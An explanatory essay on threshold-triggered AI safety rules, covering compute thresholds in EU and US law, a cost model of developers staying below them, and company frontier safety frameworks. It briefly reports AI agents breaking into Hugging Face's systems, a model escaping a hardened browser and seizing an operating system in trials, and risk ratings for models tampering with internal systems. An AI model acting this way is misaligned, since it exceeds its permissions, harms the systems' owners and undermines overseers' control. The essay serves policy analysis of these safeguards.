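# Threshold-triggered safety responses in AI: how they work and how they change behaviour

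## What a threshold trigger is

A threshold trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires someone to respond in a specified way once a measured quantity passes a specified value. Such rules are common outside AI. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and others from pollution and labour law. In AI, the quantity is usually the amount of computation used to train a model, or the model's ability to do something dangerous. The response may be a notice to a regulator, tighter security, restricted access, a pause in work or the withdrawal of a model. Companies wrote many of the early AI triggers into their own voluntary policies, and some triggers are now legally binding.

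### One trigger from measurement to response

OpenAI has had a policy of this kind, the *Preparedness Framework*, since December 2023. The current version has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

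In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it reported this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also automatically monitored every use in which the model acted through tools, including during training.

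OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, staff built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model two days later because it judged the new safeguards sufficient, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

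The threshold clearly explains the August restrictions on Astra, but it is unclear how much it explains OpenAI's two-week pause in some frontier training. In July, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* links the pause to that break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the possible Critical finding as reasons for stronger safeguards.

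### The parts of a trigger

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets closer scrutiny. To work in practice, a trigger needs a measured quantity, a threshold value, a required response, a deadline, someone who decides whether the value has been exceeded, and a condition for lifting the response.

For Astra, OpenAI measured skill at cyberattack. No single number captures that skill, so OpenAI combined benchmark scores with expert judgement. The threshold was defined in words, and terms like "many" and "hardened" can be interpreted differently. Crossing it required safeguards good enough to minimise severe harm. These must be in place by the day of release at the High level, and effectively immediately at the Critical level, where the requirement also covers development.

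The decision lay with the company. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such judgements, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August the company ruled against its own model, at some disadvantage to itself, but self-assessment has a poor precedent. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let firms decide whether it applied to them, and warn that this design can lead to "widespread null compliance".

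OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller runs on hold. If a rule omits the conditions for lifting a response, a developer can't plan how to end a pause.

### Kinds of line

Most risks rise continuously, so any threshold will put some cases on the wrong side. It will misplace fewer cases if the measured quantity is close to the harm, but the quantities closest to the harm tend to be the hardest to measure or the last to become measurable.

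A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. But it is a weak guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that better algorithms let smaller models acquire harmful abilities, while a compute threshold can leave evaluators with too many harmless large models to assess. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely a model spreads afterwards, or how much computation it uses when answering. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use compute only as a first filter to select models for closer study,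 and both the Forum and the California report take much the same view.

A capability threshold is a specified level of ability in a model, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most company policies use this kind of threshold, which is closer to the harm. Its drawback is that a model can't be tested until it exists. It also doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, or how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but neglect how likely it is to do so, which can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

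A risk threshold addresses that likelihood directly by limiting the estimated probability and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In AI, a risk threshold would let a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale and spend on safety where it does the most good. But AI has nothing comparable to aviation's long records of well-understood failures, so the estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly, by deciding how much risk is acceptable, tracing the paths by which a model could cause harm, finding the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and setting a capability threshold there.

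The last kind of threshold is a reported incident, where the trigger fires because something has gone wrong. Reporting can reveal harms that nobody anticipated, and it places little burden on a company until an incident occurs. But this trigger comes late and works only if people report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory schemes, such as those for adverse reactions to vaccines, and they advise defining incidents narrowly at first so that trivial reports do not hide serious ones.

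A newer candidate is perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that perplexity would help set the common benchmarks, alongside other evaluations, and that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Perplexity seems closer to compute than to a test of cyber skill, because it is a general measure that isn't tied to any particular harm. The other evaluations would have to provide that link.

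### If-then commitments and tripwires

Strong safeguards are expensive and slow to build, and most models do not need them. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the problem with the evaluation organisation METR in 2023, describes an approach called if-then commitments. A developer or regulator agrees in advance that if a model has a named capability, certain protections must be in place, and that deployment or development will wait if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls the named capability a tripwire.

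His example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10%. The developer could offer the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. It could store the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

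Nobody can test the dangerous ability directly, because that would involve building the weapon. Testers use easier tasks instead, such as biology questions. A low score suggests that the model lacks the ability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has it. Testers may also miss an ability that better prompting would have brought out, or mistake memorised answers for skill. Karnofsky proposes a safety buffer, which would require developers to act once tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out the Critical level follows the same logic.

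Threshold triggers have political appeal because people who think dangerous capabilities are imminent and people who think they will never arrive can accept the same commitment. The first group expects strong protections soon, and the second expects to pay for little beyond testing. Models below the threshold don't need the costly measures, so the scheme avoids slowing development needlessly. It also helps companies plan, since a company that forecasts the capability in three years knows its defences have to work by then. Karnofsky also hopes that companies will compete on safeguards once they cannot sell powerful models without them, and that voluntary trials will show regulators which rules are practical.

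Only some dangers merit a threshold trigger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for a plausible route to very large damage, with a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. He also requires that the protections be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately. AI-assisted fraud probably fails the damage test, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents.

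Karnofsky makes these arguments as a participant, and there is little evidence yet for or against them. Any agreement on a tripwire is also easiest to keep while models are far from reaching it. He expects that, as models improve, easy tests will stop reassuring anyone and vague tripwires will leave a lot open to interpretation. He proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, he thinks developers should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the capability, and act accordingly.

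The first company policies to use threshold triggers appeared in late 2023, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A US executive order from the same period, since rescinded, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. The EU put a compute threshold into law, while California's governor vetoed a bill that would have set a threshold at $100 million of training cost. California later passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit that act and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026).

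### Behaviour before and after the line

People can anticipate a threshold and act before a model reaches it. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that, under its own policy, teams such as security and red teaming (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of protection ready in time for the models that would need it. No model had yet crossed a threshold. Developers get more warning of a compute threshold than of one based on test results, because they know their compute budget before training and their test results only afterwards.

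Knowing the limit in advance can also distort the measurement. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit on risk in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to estimate the risk as lower. A company can also revise a rule it wrote itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the Critical line. The new rule may not be weaker, and in this case new monitoring arrived at the same time, adding about 20% in computing overhead.

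Groups other than developers also respond to a trigger. Deployers, the firms that build products on a model, and ordinary users have to work within the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its filters may flag legitimate work, in which case ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action, while a task that a deployer runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Rivals may use a pause to catch up, and Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause when it called for common standards. States test models and turn thresholds into law, and they have to consider that other states may not do the same.

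A trigger is stabilising if the behaviour it induces lowers the danger it responds to, and destabilising if that behaviour raises the danger. Anthropic's early hiring is a small stabilising effect, assuming the new staff got protections working sooner than otherwise. A destabilising effect would occur if a hospital technician asked Astra to look for flaws in the hospital's network, a filter stopped the task, and an attacker found a flaw first. This example is hypothetical, but OpenAI accepts that its checks can interrupt defensive work.

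A trigger can waste a lot of time without being destabilising. A filter that delays thousands of harmless programming tasks, for example, is neither stabilising nor destabilising unless it changes somebody's exposure to attack. A pause can be both, because it gives the developer time to build safeguards but also gives a less careful rival time to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on how far behind the rival was and on what the developer did with the time.

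## Compute thresholds and how developers respond to them

Lawmakers who wanted a numerical trigger have mostly chosen training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend this choice partly because compute is easy to calculate. A developer knows its compute budget before training, so it can choose whether to train the model it wanted and accept the duties that come with crossing the threshold, or train a smaller one and avoid them.

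### What each line requires

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* describes two tiers of duties in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP that can do a wide range of tasks counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it and comply with copyright law. The heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the Union as a whole. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to perform 10^25 operations.

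Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, and the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP will therefore often have to give notice before the run begins. Developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that hold it. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI operating outside human control, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

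Under Article 52, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it.

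These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments that took effect the week before gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

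A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally presume this when the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by Austria's regulator cited in Digital Magazin. A modifier would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for an entirely new systemic-risk model. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and about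 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

Modifiers often can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model. The threshold is then one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A modifier that exceeds the higher threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. The rule applies only to outside modifiers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

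California, New York and Illinois set a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times higher than Europe's, and combine it with a revenue test. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have passed 10^26 and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties, mainly to publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. A company comes under the act as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26. Europe would require it to report crossing the threshold, but California doesn't. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

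The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. Cloud companies also had to report very large computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes this as proof that such reporting is administratively feasible. But the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, and nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if a company tried to mislead.

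### Who has a reason to hold back

Digital Magazin describes the step at 10^25 as a change of regime rather than a gradual escalation. Economists call a sudden jump in costs or duties at a threshold a "notch". A simple model can predict which developers will change their plans because of a notch.

In this model, each developer has a preferred amount of training compute, the amount it would choose if there were no threshold. A small change from that amount loses the developer almost nothing, because the benefit of a slightly larger run roughly equals the extra expense. The loss grows faster as the change gets larger, so the model uses a loss of b·q², where q is the number of doublings between the preferred and actual amounts, and b is the loss from being one doubling off. Crossing the threshold costs a fixed sum K, which covers tests, staff, security, paperwork and delay.

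A developer that would like to be q doublings above the line has two options. It can stop just short and lose b·q², or cross and lose K. It stays below when b·q² is less than K, that is, when

q < √(K/b).

If b is $40 million and K is $10 million, the square root of K/b is 0.5. Half a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, so only developers that want up to about 1.4 times the threshold amount of compute hold back. These values of b and K are illustrative, because nobody has published a measurement of either.

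| Preferred scale, as a multiple of the threshold | Doublings above it (q) | Loss from stopping short | Cheaper choice when K is $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | $2.8m | Stop short |
| 1.4 | 0.49 | $9.4m | Stop short, barely |
| 2 | 1 | $40m | Cross |
| 3.8 | 1.93 | $148m | Cross |
| 10 | 3.32 | $441m | Cross |

A developer that wants ten times the threshold ignores it. K would have to exceed $441 million to change its mind.

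Making the rules more expensive has a fairly modest effect because of the square root. If K quadruples to $40 million, the limit rises only from 1.4 to 2 times the threshold. Fines don't raise the limit much either. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. If crossing the threshold adds a 2% chance of paying that maximum, K increases by $12 million and the limit rises from 1.4 to about 1.7 times the threshold.

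The value of b matters as much as K, and it probably varies a lot between companies. A frontier laboratory that sells access to hundreds of millions of people loses a great deal if its model is half the size it should be, while a small developer with a niche product may lose very little. If b is $2.5 million and K is still $10 million, the limit is two doublings, or four times the threshold. The model therefore predicts that the developers who limit an AI system's size to stay below the threshold will mostly be small ones, or those for whom the system is a sideline. California's revenue test looks sensible because it removes much of K for the companies most likely to shrink a model to avoid it. The European threshold has no such test, although a small company may be able to comply more cheaply.

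K also falls after the first crossing, because a company that has hired evaluators, secured its servers and written a framework for one model can reuse most of that for the next. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. A draft of it spared developers from repeating the safety measures for a model derived from one that had already been through them, if the new model was no more capable or risky. So the notch should mainly affect developers that have never crossed the threshold, and a company with several models over it has little reason to keep the next one under it.

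Developers just below the threshold also have an incentive to avoid small safety fixes, which could directly reduce safety. A recital to the Act counts all compute intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Suppose a developer has used 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and is considering another 1% of training to fix a safety problem. If that work counts towards the total, it takes the model over 10^25, and the small fix costs the developer K. An industry submission from 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objected to a draft rule that would add a modifier's compute to the original developer's, warning that this could lead companies to avoid minor safety modifications.

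The submission also asked for a higher threshold, so whoever filed it had an interest in finding fault with the existing one. It gave no example of a company that had skipped such work, but its reasoning still holds for any developer within a percent or two of the threshold. If a developer did skip the work, the effect would be destabilising, because the trigger would leave the model less safe than it would otherwise have been. Heim and Koessler's method would remove the problem by counting only the main training run. They argue that fine-tuning uses little compute and that remeasuring a model after every round is impractical. But they also cite estimates that later improvements can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so their method would leave out work that uses little compute but can make a model much more dangerous.

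### Looking for bunching

If developers behaved as the model predicts, training runs would cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, leaving a gap from there to about 1.4 × 10^25. An excess of cases just below a threshold, caused by people adjusting to avoid it, is called bunching. No published study appears to have measured bunching in AI training runs, at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

This is only weak evidence that developers aren't holding back, because we could hardly tell from the available data if they were. The duties are new, and few runs come near either threshold. If ten developers a year wanted a run between one and two times the threshold, with their preferences spread evenly over that doubling, only five would hold back under the illustrative values. Most large developers also don't publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large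 public database of AI models, treats even its more confident estimates as uncertain by about a factor of three, which is too imprecise to detect a gap spanning a factor of 1.4.

At least one large developer far exceeded the EU threshold. Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, several months after EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold, and trained it with nearly four times that amount of compute. Under the illustrative values, staying below the threshold would have cost Meta $148 million and saved it $10 million. Meta instead resisted the rules themselves, and in 2025 it refused to sign the code of practice. This behaviour matches the model's prediction for a company of Meta's size, though one case can't confirm the model.

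Labour economists have far better data on the same kind of problem. In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, such as setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, and following a special procedure for larger layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found clearly more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above. From this pattern, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are partly inflexible, as they considered French wages to be, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

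Legal thresholds can keep organisations below them, at considerable cost. I would be cautious about assuming the effect is as large in AI, though, because a French firm can stay at 49 employees, just below a legal threshold, for decades.

By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or two doublings. A developer whose planned compute grew at that pace would take about three months to pass through the half-doubling in which holding back is worthwhile, so the notch would delay its crossing of the threshold by about that long. Slower-growing developers could stay below the threshold for longer.

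*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) attributes part of the French bunching to firms that understate their headcount. A developer could likewise conceal some of its compute, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures that companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

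### Ability without a larger training run

Developers have ordinary ways to make a model more capable without using more compute to train it. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. The small model gains much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the compute, and it is cheaper to run. Another way is to use more compute when the model answers, by having it reason for longer or produce several answers and pick the best.

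Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. The figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would bring a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. Ansari compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them imposes a duty based on how much compute a model uses when answering.

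In the notch model, these substitutes lower b, because a developer that stops short of the threshold can recover some of what it loses. If they cut b from $40 million to $10 million, the limit rises from 1.4 to 2 times the threshold. The saving depends on how many people use the model, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers with every question. A company with a very popular product may therefore find it cheaper to train the larger model and accept the duties.

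The laws cover some of this. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, though the industry submission asked the Commission to stop, arguing that developers can't isolate the part that ends up in training. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP, which could bring in a small model with dangerous abilities. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the year's lower priorities.

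Not every such substitution is avoidance, and GPT-5 is a good example. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train, even though it was more capable. From this alone, a reader might wrongly suspect that OpenAI was trying to stay under a threshold.

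The dates don't support that suspicion. When GPT-5 came out, no American law with a 10^26 threshold was in force. The executive order had been revoked, California had not yet enacted its law, and New York's governor had not yet signed that state's bill. Both models were very probably above 10^25, so OpenAI would have had the same European duties either way. Epoch suggests a commercial reason instead. OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run, especially in reasoning, gave larger gains for the same compute, and it could apply this to a smaller model and release it sooner. Epoch expected the company to return to larger runs once it had the computing capacity.

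Better evidence of avoidance would be a developer that planned a training run above a threshold, learned that the threshold would apply, and then kept the run just below it. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer returned to its original plan after the threshold moved. Internal planning documents could show this, but public estimates of compute can't. A capable model below the threshold is exempt from the automatic duties whatever the developer's motive, but the threshold is responsible for that only if the developer would otherwise have trained a model above it.

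### How a fixed line drifts

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. They expect each year to add more models than the one before.

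A compute threshold that once covered only the most advanced model in the world now covers many that are well behind the frontier, which seems like a clear reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. Algorithms keep improving, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today may be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2023, which is a reason to lower the threshold. One reason to raise it is that cheaper computing lets smaller companies reach it, and they find the duties harder to bear. Another is that experience may show that models of a certain size pose little risk.

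Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary. Algorithmic improvements suggest a lower threshold, while more efficient hardware may suggest a higher one. The article leaves the Commission to decide whether the thresholds should track a fixed level of danger or a fixed group of leading developers.

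The notch model helps explain why companies might lobby to raise the threshold even if few of them shrink their models to stay below it. A developer that wants to use three times the threshold would lose about $100 million by staying below it, so it crosses and pays $10 million. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would save it that $10 million. The same is true for every developer that wants to use between 1.4 and ten times the current threshold, a much wider range than the one in which staying below the threshold is cheaper.

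The record so far is consistent with this, though it proves little about any one company's motives. In its submission, the industry asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than legislators had intended. It also asked for capability tests as an optional alternative to counting compute. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms.

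People with no model at stake have made similar arguments. Bertuzzi's 2025 report names Yoshua Bengio, a prominent researcher on AI risk, among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. For someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk, a higher threshold has the advantage of letting regulators focus on fewer, more capable models.

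The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole Act. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but in April Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have changed it by late November 2026, since neither its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) nor Uuk's newsletter (24 November) mentions a new figure.

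Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would give developers only temporary relief. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that now trains at 10^25 FLOP would reach the new threshold in about 20 months.

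## How test results become obligations under capability thresholds

A developer has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed a capability threshold, but a test score is only evidence about how dangerous the model is. Someone has to decide what the score means and what the company must then do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. The frameworks differ in how test scores lead to obligations.

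### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It tracks an ability only if there is a plausible and measurable route from it to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as either death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody could have caused the same harm with older tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

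Each kind of ability has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI measures the help to a novice against the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one instead, small improvements over several releases could add up to a lot of help for novices without any model reaching the threshold.

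Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that might plausibly reach a threshold. This can include a small model distilled from a larger one, if its abilities have jumped unexpectedly, so the policy covers some models that a compute threshold would miss. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance the score that would indicate a model may have reached the threshold.

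Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. It also considers how reliable the test was, so a score above the preset level isn't enough by itself to establish that the model has crossed the threshold.

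If the model is over the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that the safeguard works. For example, OpenAI could argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then makes its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting them, but the board can reverse those decisions.

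Most safeguards for a High model are due before release, but some are due earlier. OpenAI must tighten security during development, since a thief could steal an unreleased model's weights. If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale internally.

The rule for a Critical model is much stricter, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was still rewriting the policy, 11 days after the company said it could not rule out the Critical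 level for Astra.

OpenAI had meanwhile adopted stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not meet them. This complied with the rule if those controls amounted to a Critical standard, but outsiders had no published standard to compare them with. A company that doesn't define its response until a model crosses the threshold has a lot of freedom when the rule is supposed to constrain it.

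### Anthropic's argued case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally worked similarly, with a fixed package of protections for each level of capability. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates.

The policy still has capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records updates to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. But much of the report is an argument built from separate claims. To reach an overall assessment of the risk that a model might act against its developer's intentions, for example, Anthropic combines the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected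 harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that its monitoring would probably prevent some of the worst outcomes.

An argument like this can include evidence that no single test captures, such as how earlier models behaved in practice, but readers can't easily tell what finding would change its conclusion. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. The change shows that the company became more worried, but readers can't tell from two verbal ratings how much more likely harm had become, or how much further the rating could rise before the company had to act.

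Anthropic judges these matters itself, although outsiders review some of its work. Under version 3, it dropped its earlier promise to stop if it could not provide enough assurance of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin that includes this change. The obligations apply to models even before release. Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, and its August report covered unreleased models, one of which staff were already using heavily.

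Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap produces a different sort of obligation, a goal with a fixed date. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in the company's public bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap 13 days later. A dated goal like this is easy to check, but the deadline doesn't move earlier if a dangerous model arrives sooner than expected.

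### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without protections could cause severe harm. These levels cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. The company runs early warning evaluations at intervals, each with an alert threshold low enough to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

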